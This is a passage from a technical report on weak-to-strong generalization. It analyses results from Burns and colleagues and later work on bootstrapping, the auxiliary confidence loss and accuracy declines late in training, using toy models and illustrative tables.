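With independent noise, PGR rises as on the language tasks, but misfit falls, so better students agree more with the teacher, whereas Burns and colleagues found that they agree less. With identical noise, PGR falls and misfit rises, as they did in chess. The student's error also rises at the end, from 0.15 at θ = 0.9 to 0.16 at θ = 1. However, the example gets the levels wrong, because it gives a PGR near 1 for the smallest students, while the smallest chess teachers produced a PGR near zero.

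The language pattern of rising PGR and falling agreement needs a student that can express some of the teacher's noise on its own. Let the student have y as one feature, plus other features that capture a share k of the variance of ζ. It then copies that share of the noise, and

PGR = η(1 − k), misfit = η(1 − η)(1 − k).

PGR and misfit both rise with student size if larger students capture less of the teacher's noise (a lower k), and both fall if larger students capture more. At k = 1, the student reproduces its teacher exactly, so PGR is zero.

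The kernel account is therefore consistent with both the language and the chess results. It derives the language result, including the falling agreement, from the claim that larger models' features contain less of a small model's noise. That claim is plausible, but in the published work so far it little more than restates the finding that larger students copy fewer errors. Measuring k from the features alone, before any training on weak labels, would make it an explanation.

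The table also applies only to squared error. As in the original example, rescaling a single feature doesn't change the sign of a prediction, so PGR measured by accuracy is 1 in every row. The version with extra features doesn't have this problem, because copied noise changes which answers the student gets right.

### Disagreement without gain in chess

The chess results are the hardest for misfit accounts to explain. Larger chess students disagreed more with their teachers, and according to the theorem a larger misfit should guarantee a larger gain. But with the smallest teachers, accuracy hardly changed as the students grew. Either one of the theorem's assumptions fails in chess, or agreement and accuracy are poor measures of the theorem's misfit and gain.

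The substitution is a problem. The student's gain in accuracy is the number of teacher mistakes it corrects minus the number of new mistakes it makes. Disagreement is the sum of those two numbers, plus the number of puzzles on which the two models choose different wrong moves. The gain in accuracy can therefore never exceed the disagreement, whereas the theorem guarantees a gain in squared error at least as large as the misfit.

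Different wrong answers can't occur on a yes-or-no task, but a chess position offers dozens of them. Here are invented figures for 100 puzzles, of which the teacher solves 30:

| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's mistakes corrected | 10 | 12 |
| New mistakes | 5 | 7 |
| Both wrong, different moves | 25 | 31 |
| Agreement | 60 | 50 |
| Puzzles solved | 35 | 35 |

Agreement with the teacher drops by ten points, and accuracy doesn't change. Agreement on the teacher's errors also falls, from 35 of 70 puzzles to 27, because the larger student replaces more of the teacher's bad moves with different bad moves. For chess, Burns and colleagues report agreement over all puzzles, so we can't tell how much of the real decline came from students replacing the teacher's errors with their own.

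The theorem might even hold for the students' probabilities. A student can give the right move a higher probability than its teacher did and still rank another move higher, which would lower its error without raising its accuracy. The loss on the true moves would show whether this happened.

The assumption that the student can represent the truth is usually blamed, since Mulgund and Pabbaraju traced most of their own shortfall to it. That explanation fits chess less well. When the student can't represent the truth, misfit can exceed the gain, but the excess should tend to shrink as the ceiling improves. Larger models have better ceilings, yet in chess the excess seems to have grown with size.

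The training assumption is a better candidate. The theorem assumes that the student fits the teacher as closely as it can over the whole population of puzzles. The actual students saw 50,000 puzzles, five times each, with only the teacher's single preferred move as the label and no early stopping. A large model can memorize many of those moves without learning a rule that generalizes to new positions. Its disagreement with the teacher on a new puzzle may then come from its pretraining or from chance in that training run, and the theorem does not show that such disagreement is an improvement.

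Some students ended less accurate than they were before finetuning, which also suggests that training is part of the cause. Finetuning on the weak labels made them lose some of the better moves they could already find, and no way of counting agreement explains that loss. The agreement measure can account for the odd relation between agreement and gain, but probably not for the whole reversal.

### Bootstrapping through intermediate sizes

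If chess students do well with a slightly smaller teacher and badly with a much smaller one, several small steps might work better than one large one. Burns and colleagues tried this and called it bootstrapping. The smallest model labels puzzles for a larger one, which labels puzzles for the next. They used two intermediate sizes before the final student, with 50,000 new puzzles at each step.

In chess, bootstrapping improved PGR, most of all for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size where it had flattened under direct training. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on the preference data. Burns and colleagues think this makes sense because PGR on these tasks did not fall as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so there was less to gain from small steps.

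That explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Suppose each training step recovered 40% of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the student's ceiling. Suppose also that the original teacher had an accuracy of 60%, an intermediate model had a ceiling of 70%, and the final student had a ceiling of 80%. Training the final student directly would bring it to 68%. Training the intermediate model first would bring that model to 64%, and using it as the teacher would then bring the final student to 70.4%. Bootstrapping should therefore help even when PGR doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

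An intermediate student trained on weak labels barely helped on language tasks, so it is probably a worse teacher than its accuracy suggests. Its remaining errors are the ones that a pretrained model learned easily, so the next model may learn them easily too.

In the toy example, bootstrapping raises PGR only if the teacher's and the intermediate model's noise are sufficiently correlated. With η = 0.6, an intermediate model with θ = 0.8 and a final student with θ = 1, direct training gives a PGR of 0.60. Bootstrapping lowers this to 0.32 if the noise is independent, because the intermediate model shrinks the signal a second time, and raises it to 0.74 if the noise is identical. The break-even correlation is about 0.61.

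Strongly shared noise also made PGR fall with student size in the table above. So in this example, one assumption produces all three chess observations: falling PGR, falling agreement and a benefit from bootstrapping. But it does so only in squared error, and the levels are wrong, so it is a hypothesis to test on chess models rather than an explanation.

Later results give little reason to expect more from bootstrapping on language data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, bootstrapping raised the 7B Qwen student's accuracy by 0.1 points, made no difference for the Llama student, and lowered the 14B Qwen student's accuracy by about one point, which reduced its PGR from 50% to 39%.

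EleutherAI tried a version without any change in size. The team had the trained student relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated the process. Performance didn't consistently improve. The projection argument predicts this for linear heads without a penalty, because the second student can represent the first student's function exactly, and its closest fit is therefore that same function.

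## Why does the confidence loss help?

The auxiliary confidence loss mixes the weak labels with the student's own answers during training, whereas EleutherAI replaced the weak labels with the student's answers between training runs. The confidence loss was the best method Burns and colleagues found for the language tasks, but most weak-to-strong theories have no equivalent.

### The loss

Here w and s are the teacher's and the student's probabilities that the answer is yes, and ŝ is the student's thresholded prediction, which is 1 if s is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The student trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but towards the target

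(1 − α)w + αŝ.

Suppose the teacher gives 0.3, the student's prediction thresholds to 1, and α is 0.75. The confidence loss then pulls the student towards 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, a fairly confident yes, whereas plain finetuning would pull it towards 0.3. If the student's prediction had thresholded to 0, the confidence loss's target would have been 0.075.

Over the first 20% of training, Burns and colleagues raised α linearly from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and from 0 to 0.5 for the rest. The student therefore had some time to learn the task from the weak labels before its own answers had much weight in the loss.

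They also reset the threshold for each batch so that exactly half of the predictions were above it. In a batch of 32, the 16 examples with the highest s get a 1 and the others get a 0. This uses the fact that the classes are balanced, and it keeps a student that has drifted towards answering yes to everything from training itself further in that direction. Balancing made little difference for most model pairs and datasets, but it helped a lot in a few settings. They got negative results with confidence losses on very unbalanced data and when they left the balancing out. Balancing is practical only when there are few possible answers, so it doesn't suit predicting chess moves.

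### Results in 2023 and since

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap, even with the smallest teachers. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with plain finetuning. The loss also had little effect or hurt performance on datasets where larger models did worse even when trained on true labels.

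Students trained with the confidence loss agreed with their teachers less, mainly because they copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the most successful settings, students matched the correct answers more often than they matched the teachers whose labels they had trained on.

The largest students also had a higher α, so part of their advantage over smaller students could come from the greater weight on the confidence loss rather than from their size.

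Later experiments on open models found much smaller effects. EleutherAI used α = 0.5 and set the threshold to the median of the latest 32 predictions. The confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but one-sided tests that account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. EleutherAI estimates that the 2023 effect was also small for models of roughly this size, so the two results don't conflict.

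Xu and colleagues compared the confidence loss with plain cross-entropy on four datasets. CAI-Harmless and HH-RLHF contain public preference data on harmless and helpful replies, Amazon Polarity contains product reviews, and ImageNet contains photographs. They also tested reverse cross-entropy, which is discussed below.

| Dataset | Model pairs | Change in accuracy with the confidence loss (points) | Change in accuracy with reverse cross-entropy (points) |
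|---|---|---|---|
| CAI-Harmless | 6 | −0.4 to +0.6; higher in 1 | −1.1 to +0.7; higher in 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 6 | 0.0 to +1.7; higher in 6 | +0.2 to +1.4; higher in 6 |
| Amazon Polarity | 3 | +0.3 to +0.6; higher in 3 | 0.0 to +0.8; higher in 2 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 0.0 and +1.4 | −17.0 and −12.1 |

The results reported for the confidence loss are the best of several settings, which makes the loss look better than it would at a typical setting. It is also unclear which warm-up schedule Xu and colleagues used. Their printed formula increases the weight on the weak label from zero, which is the reverse of the 2023 schedule, but this may just be a notation error.

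On ImageNet, only the student with the much higher ceiling gained, which resembles the 2023 pattern. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight benefit on CAI-Harmless with GPT-2 models, where Xu and colleagues mostly found slight harm. None of these language tests has a gap close to the widest one in 2023, so the original experiment is still the only evidence for the jump from 25% to nearly 80%.

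### What thresholding changes

The calculations from here on are original to this report unless credited to a named work. The first shows what would happen if the student's own prediction entered the target without thresholding.

On a yes-or-no task, the student computes a score z and converts it to a probability s. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to z is s minus the target.

1. With plain finetuning, the gradient is s − w.
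2. Now use the target (1 − α)w + αs, and treat the s inside it as a fixed number when computing the gradient.
3. The gradient becomes s − (1 − α)w − αs = (1 − α)(s − w).

Every example's gradient shrinks by the same factor, so it is zero in the same places as before. The extra term therefore slows training but leaves the solution unchanged. Adam, the optimizer that EleutherAI used, largely cancels the slowdown because it scales each step by the recent size of the gradients. The solution can change if training includes a penalty on large weights that doesn't shrink along with the gradient, because the penalty then becomes relatively stronger, by a factor of four at α = 0.75.

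With thresholding, the gradient of the confidence loss with respect to the student's logit is (1 − α)(s − w) + α(s − ŝ), where s is the student's prediction, w is the weak label, ŝ is the student's prediction thresholded to 0 or 1, and α is the weight on the confidence term. The second term pushes the student towards the side of the threshold it is already on. Without thresholding, ŝ equals s and the second term vanishes. The loss then only shrinks the gradient from the weak labels, which slows training and makes any regularization penalty relatively stronger. Any other lasting effect must therefore come from the thresholding.

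It matters that the self-target stays fixed. If gradients flow through an unthresholded self-target, the extra term becomes, as EleutherAI points out, a penalty on the student's entropy (its uncertainty), which does push towards confidence. Burns and colleagues found that losses of this kind helped linear probes but generally did worse than the thresholded loss in full finetuning. EleutherAI's entropy penalty was not convincingly better than plain cross-entropy either.

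Two other variants that Burns and colleagues tried fit the derivation well. The first used as its target the geometric mean of the teacher's and student's probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. If the student's prediction can vary freely on each example, it settles where s equals the target. For this target, that happens only at s = w, which is also the solution under plain finetuning. This variant gave no boost. The second used the product of the two probabilities. That target is always closer to the teacher's preferred answer than the student's current prediction is, so it pushes the student to become certain of whatever the teacher preferred. This variant beat plain finetuning on two language tasks but performed much less well than the thresholded loss. These preliminary experiments suggest that sharper predictions account for some of the gain and that the student's ability to disagree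 with the teacher accounts for more.

If the threshold is near 0.5, a student can keep its own answer despite the teacher's label whenever α is at least 0.5. In the earlier example, with w = 0.3 and α = 0.75, a student at 0.6 moves up to 0.825 and a student at 0.4 moves down to 0.075. Both answers are stable, whereas plain training would bring both students to 0.3. The teacher's label still affects how confident the student becomes, but it no longer determines the student's answer. At α = 0.2, the value used in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, a teacher's probability above 0.625 or below 0.375 still determines the student's answer, which may be why the benefit there was slight.

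The kernel theories do not model the confidence loss. The derivation above also holds for squared error, so a self-target without a threshold adds no new effect in that setting.Sharpening the self-target with a threshold breaks the linear dependence on the labels that the theories use to derive their formulas.

Adding a threshold to the toy example from Xue and colleagues would repair the shrinkage but leave accuracy unchanged, and accuracy is the measure that rose in 2023.

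### Self-training theory

Training a model on its own predictions is an old technique in semi-supervised learning, where most examples have no labels. Burns and colleagues cite theoretical work on this technique as a precedent for their loss. The closest result, from Wei, Shen and colleagues' *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020), uses an expansion condition that Lang and colleagues later adapted.

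Their student learns from fixed labels produced by another model, with an added penalty for changing its answer when an input changes slightly. The theorem assumes that the teacher mislabels less than a third of each class, and that any small enough part of a class has neighbours making up more than three times its share. Let c be the smaller of that expansion factor and 1 divided by the teacher's highest error rate in any class. Then

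student error ≤ (2/(c − 1)) × teacher error + (2c/(c − 1)) × μ,

where μ is the share of examples so close to another class that a slight change could alter the true answer.

If the teacher mislabels 10% of each class, the expansion factor c is 6 and μ is negligible, the student's error is at most 4%. If the teacher mislabels 30%, c can't exceed 3.33, so the bound on the student's error is at best about 26%. The theorem doesn't cover a teacher with 60% accuracy, and Burns and colleagues mention weak labels that bad.

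The theorem explains how a student can correct fixed labels, but the confidence loss adds labels that change as the student learns. Wei and colleagues note that entropy minimization is closely related to updating the labels at every step, and in some settings equivalent to it. The theorem could therefore be applied using the student's own thresholded answers as labels. A large student is more likely to have an error below a third and to treat paraphrases consistently, and the theorem would then guarantee an improvement. A small student may not meet these conditions, and without the guarantee it could either improve or get worse. This reading explains why the confidence loss helps at large gaps between supervisor and student. It is consistent with the harm at small gaps but doesn't predict it.

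Another problem is that the theorem relies on a consistency penalty, which the confidence loss lacks. Burns and colleagues tried a similar penalty by having the student rephrase each input and penalizing it for answering the two versions differently. This brought no improvement on a selected subset of the language datasets, whereas the confidence loss helped a great deal, even though the theorem doesn't include it. The students may already have been consistent across such mild rephrasings, in which case the test provides little evidence about expansion.

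The bound from Lang and colleagues requires only that the student be robust, even without an explicit penalty. The confidence loss worsens this bound by raising the student's disagreement with the teacher. It may also improve the bound by moving predictions away from the threshold, so that fewer of them cross it when someone rephrases the examples.

If e is the teacher's error rate on a class, each extra point of disagreement raises the bound by one point, and each one-point drop in non-robustness lowers it by 2e/(1 − 2e) points. That reduction is four points at e = 0.4 but only a quarter of a point at e = 0.1. If the loss lowered non-robustness by one point for every point of disagreement it added, it would tighten the bound for teachers with error rates above 0.25 and loosen it for those below.

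This is the right kind of prediction, since a worse teacher means a larger gap for a given student. But it doesn't explain why the confidence loss helps a large student but hurts a small one when both have the same teacher. The prediction is also about an upper bound on the error, which can rise while the actual error falls. Nobody has reported measuring how the confidence loss affects robustness.

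### Larger misfit and lower entropy

The confidence loss increases misfit, but the misfit theorem doesn't guarantee a corresponding gain, because the loss is designed to move the student away from its closest fit to the teacher.

The identity gain = misfit + 2c still holds, but c can now be negative. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, and the confidence loss moves the student from 0.6 to 0.9. Misfit, measured in squared error, rises from 0 to 0.09 whatever the true answer is. If the true answer is yes, the student's error falls from 0.16 to 0.01. If it is no, the error rises from 0.36 to 0.81. We therefore can't tell from misfit alone whether the confidence loss helps or harms the student.

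Xu and colleagues connect the loss to their own bound for cross-entropy, which doesn't require the student to be the closest fit:

student loss ≤ teacher loss − R + H + ε.

R is the reverse cross-entropy between student and teacher, defined in the next part, and H is the student's average entropy. They conclude that lower entropy favours weak-to-strong generalization, which matches the purpose of the confidence loss.

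R − H is the misfit in reverse KL divergence, so lowering H with R held constant increases the misfit. The remainder, ε, also changes, because it contains the logarithms of the student's probabilities, which grow without limit as the student approaches certainty. If even a few of the student's confident answers are wrong, ε can become larger than the rest of the bound. In this theory, confidence therefore helps only when it is justified. The theory doesn't determine when that is, so it allows both the benefit for large students and the harm for small ones.

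### Reverse KL

Some theorists recommend finetuning with reverse KL divergence, which the misfit theorems assume, instead of the usual forward KL divergence. The practical argument, which Xu and colleagues attribute to earlier work, is that reverse KL is mode-seeking, meaning that a student that can't match all of its teacher's predictions concentrates on the ones where the teacher is most confident.

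Suppose the student can't tell three examples apart, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.2 of being a yes. With forward KL, the student predicts the average probability, 0.48, and leans towards no. With reverse KL, it averages the log-odds instead and predicts 0.56, because the one confident yes outweighs the two less confident noes. This is an improvement if the teacher's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated.

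Reverse cross-entropy is reverse KL without the term that rewards uncertainty, so on these three examples it would push the student's probability all the way to 1. On a single example, it pushes the student towards certainty in the teacher's preferred answer.

Reverse cross-entropy is therefore a poor explanation of the confidence loss. The two losses differ most on examples where the student might correct its teacher. When the teacher gives yes a probability of 0.3 and the student favours yes, reverse cross-entropy pulls the student's probability towards 0, while the confidence loss pulls it towards 0.825.

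The confidence loss and reverse cross-entropy may still work partly the same way, since both make predictions sharper. On the two preference datasets, they changed accuracy in the same direction for all 12 model pairs, raising it on HH-RLHF and mostly lowering it on CAI-Harmless. Students reached only 66% to 71% accuracy on HH-RLHF and over 92% on CAI-Harmless, so sharpening may help mainly when the labels are uncertain. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, reverse cross-entropy lowered the students' accuracy by 12 to 17 points, while the confidence loss did not reduce it.

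Xu and colleagues also shrank labels towards 0.5 until they were nearly uninformative. Students trained with reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate, while those trained with ordinary cross-entropy quickly got worse. This is good evidence that reverse cross-entropy is robust to low-confidence labels, but not that it is robust to wrong ones, because shrinking a label doesn't change which answer it favours.

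*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* added the confidence term to both ordinary and reverse cross-entropy, using GPT-2 models on CAI-Harmless. The reverse version was consistently better, so reverse cross-entropy provided a benefit that the confidence term, at its low setting of α = 0.2, did not.

The reverse KL argument concerns the teacher's confidence and has no term for the size of the gap between teacher and student, so it does not explain why the confidence loss helps large students and slightly harms small ones.

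### When the student's answers become fixed

The stability calculation suggests why the confidence loss sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. Once α reaches 0.5, the loss tends to preserve whatever answers the student has at that point. This should help if those answers are better than the ones further plain training would produce, and hurt if they are worse.

The language models trained for two passes over the data, and α rose to its maximum over the first 20% of training, which is 40% of the first pass. The student therefore saw the other 60% of the examples for the first time with α already at its maximum. Its answer to such an example came from pretraining and from other examples, not from that example's weak label, and a wrong label could no longer easily overturn it. That would explain why students trained with the loss copy fewer of the weak supervisor's mistakes.

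Students with much weaker teachers often reach their best accuracy early and then decline, so preserving their early answers helps. When the gap between student and teacher is small, accuracy usually keeps rising throughout training, so preserving early answers prevents part of that rise. On this view, the harm is slight because a small student's early and final answers don't differ much.

Whether the confidence loss helps depends on how the student's early answers compare with the answers it would have ended up with under plain training. It isn't enough for the student to be more accurate than its teacher, which on a yes-or-no task means it is right in most of their disagreements. Small students in 2023 usually were more accurate than their teachers, but the loss didn't help them.

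*A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* also found a drawback to preserving the strong model's answers. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini was taught a style of answering from a weaker model's examples. The team couldn't change the loss function, so as a substitute it paired every training question with two answers, one from the teacher and one from the strong model itself. This improved accuracy over plain weak training, but the student picked up less of the style. Reinforcing what a model would have answered anyway protects its knowledge but also weakens what it learns from the teacher. This tradeoff is worse for a small student, which has less knowledge to protect.

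This explanation is still a hypothesis. The stability calculation treats each example separately, but in a real network, training on one example also changes the answers to others. The threshold moves with each batch, so an answer near the middle can change sides. If the explanation is right, then across datasets and model pairs, the loss should help where plain training lowers the student's accuracy after the warm-up and hurt where plain training raises it. Delaying the warm-up should then help small students and hurt large ones. Xu and colleagues tried warm-ups lasting 20%, 50% and all of training, but they report only the best result for each pair.

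## Why does accuracy fall late in training?

Burns and colleagues often saw accuracy on both language tasks and preference data rise and then fall when the student was much stronger than its teacher. Accuracy typically kept rising to the end of training when the two models were closer in strength.

The clearest evidence comes from the preference data, where students trained for a single pass. Their accuracy began to drop well before the pass ended, while every example was still new to them, so memorizing repeated examples can't explain the drop. The students were probably learning the teacher's mistakes that carry over to new inputs.

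### How much accuracy the students lost

Burns and colleagues estimated the drop in accuracy by picking the point in training where true accuracy was highest. They call this cheating and use it only as a reference, because a developer without true labels couldn't do it.

| Setting | Compared with | Extra PGR from stopping at the best moment |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | End of training | About 15 points |
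| Language tasks | Stopping by weak labels | About 10 points |
| Language tasks, large gaps only | Stopping by weak labels | About 15 points |
| The same, with the confidence loss | Stopping by weak labels | About 5 points |
| Preference data | End of training | About 5 points |

These figures are slightly too high, because the best of several noisy measurements is partly luck. This matters most for the two 5-point figures.

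On the language tasks, stopping training based on held-out weak labels recovered only about 5 of the 15 points. This method can limit memorization of individual training labels, because a student that memorizes them stops improving on the held-out ones. But a student that learns the teacher's systematic mistakes keeps getting better at predicting held-out weak labels, so training continues. This suggests that copied mistakes caused most of the loss. The main language results of 2023 already use weak-label stopping, so they still include the loss it doesn't prevent.

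### Later measurements

Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia students for extra passes over 4,000 weakly labelled preference examples about harmless replies. With more passes, the students' accuracy fell, and so did their calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. The small teachers were less accurate but well calibrated, so the students became more like them in both respects.

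The largest student, GPT-2-XL, ended below its teacher's accuracy of 90.95%. A perfect copy of the teacher would have matched that accuracy, so the student must have made mistakes the teacher didn't, probably by memorizing labels it had seen many times. The experiment confirms that long training can reduce accuracy, but it doesn't separate memorization from imitation or isolate the fall within a single pass.

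*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* uses "overfitting" more loosely, to mean learning the teacher's wrong answers at any point in training. The team sampled ten worked solutions per question from the teacher, took the most common answer, and kept only questions on which enough of the ten agreed. After training on these questions, the student answered the discarded ones. The team then trained a fresh copy of the student on the kept questions and on the discarded questions that the first student had answered consistently.

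| Student | Test | PGR, plain | PGR, filtered | PGR, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7% | 99% | 120% |
| Llama 3 70B | MATH (harder problems) | 36% | 113% | 121% |
| DeepSeek 67B | GSM8K | 51% | 83% | 90% |
| DeepSeek 67B | MATH | 66% | 120% | 127% |

Wrong labels clearly reduce these students' accuracy a lot, although part of the improvement may come from the vote among ten answers, which makes the remaining labels more accurate. The results don't show when the damage occurred, because a student that learned wrong answers from the first step would benefit from filtering just as much as one that learned them late.

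The team also argues that strict filtering removes too many hard questions. As they raised the agreement threshold, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale. But for Llama on GSM8K, raising the threshold from 70% to 80% lowered accuracy only from 80.28% to 80.06%, a difference of about three test problems.

Burns and colleagues had much less success with filtering. They kept the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate and stopped helping at 70% to 80%. The Llama teacher's accuracy on GSM8K was about 75%, judging by the reported PGR, so label accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. Errors may do more harm in worked solutions than in yes-or-no labels, or the stricter filter may have discarded too many examples.

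### A student with two features

Kernel theories can produce the rise and fall in accuracy with a very simple model. Suppose a student has two independent features, so that each function it can learn is a pair of weights. The true weights are (1, 0), and the teacher's labels follow (0.9, 0.5), so the teacher is almost right on the useful feature but puts a large mistaken weight on the other.

The student starts at (0, 0) and learns by gradient descent with very small steps. It learns the useful feature at rate 1 and the other at rate 0.1, because the useful feature varies more in the data. At time t its weights are

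0.9 × (1 − e^(−t)) and 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.1t)).

Here, error is a model's squared distance from the truth, and misfit is the student's squared distance from the teacher. The student can represent the truth exactly, so the ceiling's error is zero.

| Time | Student's weights | Student error | Misfit | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.57, 0.05) | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 3 | (0.86, 0.13) | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
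| 10 | (0.90, 0.32) | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| End | (0.90, 0.50) | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |

The student learns the true pattern before it learns the teacher's mistake. Its error is lowest at about time 3.2, then rises back to the teacher's 0.26. Misfit falls throughout training, so held-out weak labels can't be used to tell when to stop. The calculation assumes a constant supply of new examples, so it reproduces a drop in accuracy that starts before any example repeats.

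Accuracy behaves a little differently. Suppose the task is to predict whether the useful feature is positive, both features are normally distributed with equal variance, and the learning rates are unchanged. A student starting from zero then reaches its best accuracy almost at once, because its first steps point nearly in the right direction. The weights are too small, but their size doesn't affect a yes-or-no answer. Accuracy only falls from then on, so the example as it stands explains the fall but not the early rise.

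A more realistic starting point fixes this. Burns and colleagues initialized their classifiers with weights from the language model's output layer, so the students began with an arbitrary rule. If the student starts with a weight of 0.5 on a third, irrelevant feature, and training removes that weight at rate 1, accuracy rises from 50% to 90% at time 1 and 95% at time 3, then falls to 89% at time 10 and finally to the teacher's 84%.

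Medvedev and colleagues prove that a student can outperform its teacher when training stops early. In their simulations, the ratio of student error to teacher error falls well below 1, then with further training returns to 1 as the student comes to mimic its teacher.

They overstate the role of early stopping in the 2023 setup by calling it crucial. The student models for chess and preference data trained without it and still usually beat their teachers. Early stopping made those gains larger, but most runs evidently ended long before the student had become a copy of its teacher.

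In the theorem for ReLU networks, the stopping time grows with the logarithm of the teacher's width. A student with a better teacher can therefore train for longer, which may be why accuracy keeps rising when the gap is small. The two-feature student also peaks later when its teacher is better. Labels of (0.95, 0.1) move its best stopping time from about 3.2 to about 5.4. By time 5, the student with the worse teacher is past its best, while the student with the better teacher is still improving.

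In kernel theories, accuracy falls late in training if the student learns the patterns that make up the true function quickly and those that make up the teacher's mistakes more slowly. If the rates were reversed, the student would copy the mistakes first and approach the true function later. The prediction-gap theorem of Xue and colleagues and the misfit theorem of Charikar and colleagues describe a student that has finished training and have no term for time, so they apply to training curves only when combined with this account of gradient descent.

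The classification bound of Yao and colleagues, by contrast, applies at any point in training. As training reduces misfit, the maximum difference between the student's error and its teacher's shrinks. The corresponding rule for squared error is that the square roots of the two errors differ by at most the square root of the misfit. Under this rule, the student's error in the example can be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.78 at time 3. By time 10, the lower limit is 0.106, just under the actual error of 0.110.

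The bound therefore implies that accuracy must fall late in training if the student has a substantial lead and misfit then shrinks towards zero. It doesn't determine whether the student ever gains such a lead, so by itself it allows the observed curve but doesn't predict it.

### Forgetting a pattern

A student whose features change during training can also lose something it has already learned. In Oh and colleagues' 20,000-label simulation, for example, the student's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to roughly the teacher's level.

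They don't prove that accuracy falls late in training, but they offer an explanation based on the training loss, which gives little weight to examples the student already fits and a lot to those it doesn't. In their simulation, 30% of examples contain both the easy signal and the hard one that the teacher can't use. The teacher labels nearly all of these correctly. Another 30% contain only the hard signal, and the teacher mislabels half of them.

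1. Early on, all examples have similar weight. Among those containing the hard signal, right labels outnumber wrong ones by three to one, so the student learns the signal.
2. The student then becomes very confident on examples with both signals, and these almost stop contributing.
3. The remaining influence comes from the hard-only examples. If the student gives the true answer 88% confidence on them, an example with the right label has a weight of 0.12 and one with the wrong label has 0.88.
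4. Right and wrong labels are equally common among these examples, so the wrong ones dominate and push the student back towards guessing.

This mechanism requires the loss to shift weight toward the examples that the teacher got wrong. Cross-entropy does this, and squared error on fixed features does it much less. The teacher's mistakes don't need to be slow to learn.

The simulated student made up to 10,000 passes over its data, however, so it isn't a model of a fall within one pass.

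### Larger students copy less and fall further

The student's accuracy is most likely to fall when the gap between student and teacher is large. But larger students also agree less with their teachers' mistakes. If copying those mistakes causes the fall, we might expect students that copy less to lose less accuracy.

The two findings are compatible, because agreement describes where a student ends up and the fall describes how far it has moved. Here are two students with the same teacher, (0.9, 0.5), in runs that end at time 5:

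| | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for the useful feature | 0.5 | 3 |
| Rate for the mistaken feature | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Lowest error during the run | 0.069, at the end | 0.015, at time 1.6 |
| Error at the end | 0.069 | 0.037 |
| Share of the mistake copied by the end | 39% | 33% |

The larger student copies less of the teacher's mistake and finishes with a lower error than the smaller student, but it is the only one whose error rises late in training. It learns the true pattern early, so it has no further improvement to offset the mistake it is copying. The smaller student copies the mistake too, but it is still learning the true pattern, and that improvement outweighs the added error.

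I chose these rates for illustration; they don't come from any theory. Kernel accounts are consistent with accuracy falling most for large students, but also with it falling most for small ones. Measuring how often students of several sizes repeat the teacher's mistakes during training would show whether larger students start out copying far fewer of them.

It would also clear up an ambiguity in the 2023 paper. The paper's discussion of agreement describes students trained without early stopping, but its appendix says that training on language tasks was stopped early using weak labels. If training stopped sooner for larger students, that could partly explain why they copied less.

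### Unlimited weak labels

Burns and colleagues expect a PGR of zero when weak labels are unlimited, and Medvedev and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their wide networks. The two-feature student also ends with a PGR of zero.

Misfit accounts can lead to a different answer. If the student cannot express some of the teacher's mistakes, it will not learn them, however much data it trains on.

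The example shows this if we add a third feature that the teacher mistakenly uses with a weight of 0.3 and that the student lacks. The teacher's error becomes 0.26 + 0.09 = 0.35. The student still ends with an error of 0.26, so its PGR falls from a peak of about 0.89 and levels off at about 0.26.

Both sides accept that a student that copies its supervisor perfectly gains nothing, but they disagree about whether misfit reaches zero. A network the size of GPT-4 surely has enough capacity to represent a small model's mistakes on yes-or-no questions, which favours Burns and colleagues. But finetuning from a pretrained starting point may not find that function, and larger students' lower agreement with their supervisors suggests that finding it is at least slow.

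Existing results weakly suggest that the student's advantage falls to zero as weak labels become more plentiful. The advantage shrank in Oh and colleagues' MNIST test, but the results were noisy and every student made 300 passes over its data. Yao and colleagues' long runs also repeated data, reusing 4,000 labels instead of adding new ones, so they don't show the effect of more labels.

A better experiment would use one pair of models with a large performance gap and train the student on ten, a hundred and a thousand times the usual number of weak labels, using each label once. Chess would suit this well because positions are easy to generate, the teacher can label any number of them, and a chess engine can supply reference moves for the test. If Burns and colleagues are right, misfit and PGR should both keep falling towards zero as the number of labels grows. If the student can't express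 some of the teacher's mistakes, both should level off above zero.

Slow learning can look like a plateau, because a mistake learned at a thousandth of the usual rate would barely appear in a run of ordinary length. The experimenters could check for this by training a second copy of the student only on positions the teacher gets wrong, with the teacher's moves as labels. If that copy learned to predict the teacher's mistakes on new positions, the student would be capable of learning them, and a plateau in the main run would more likely reflect slow learning. If it did not, the result would be harder to interpret, because the cause could be the training method or the student's limits.

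### Regularization that did not help

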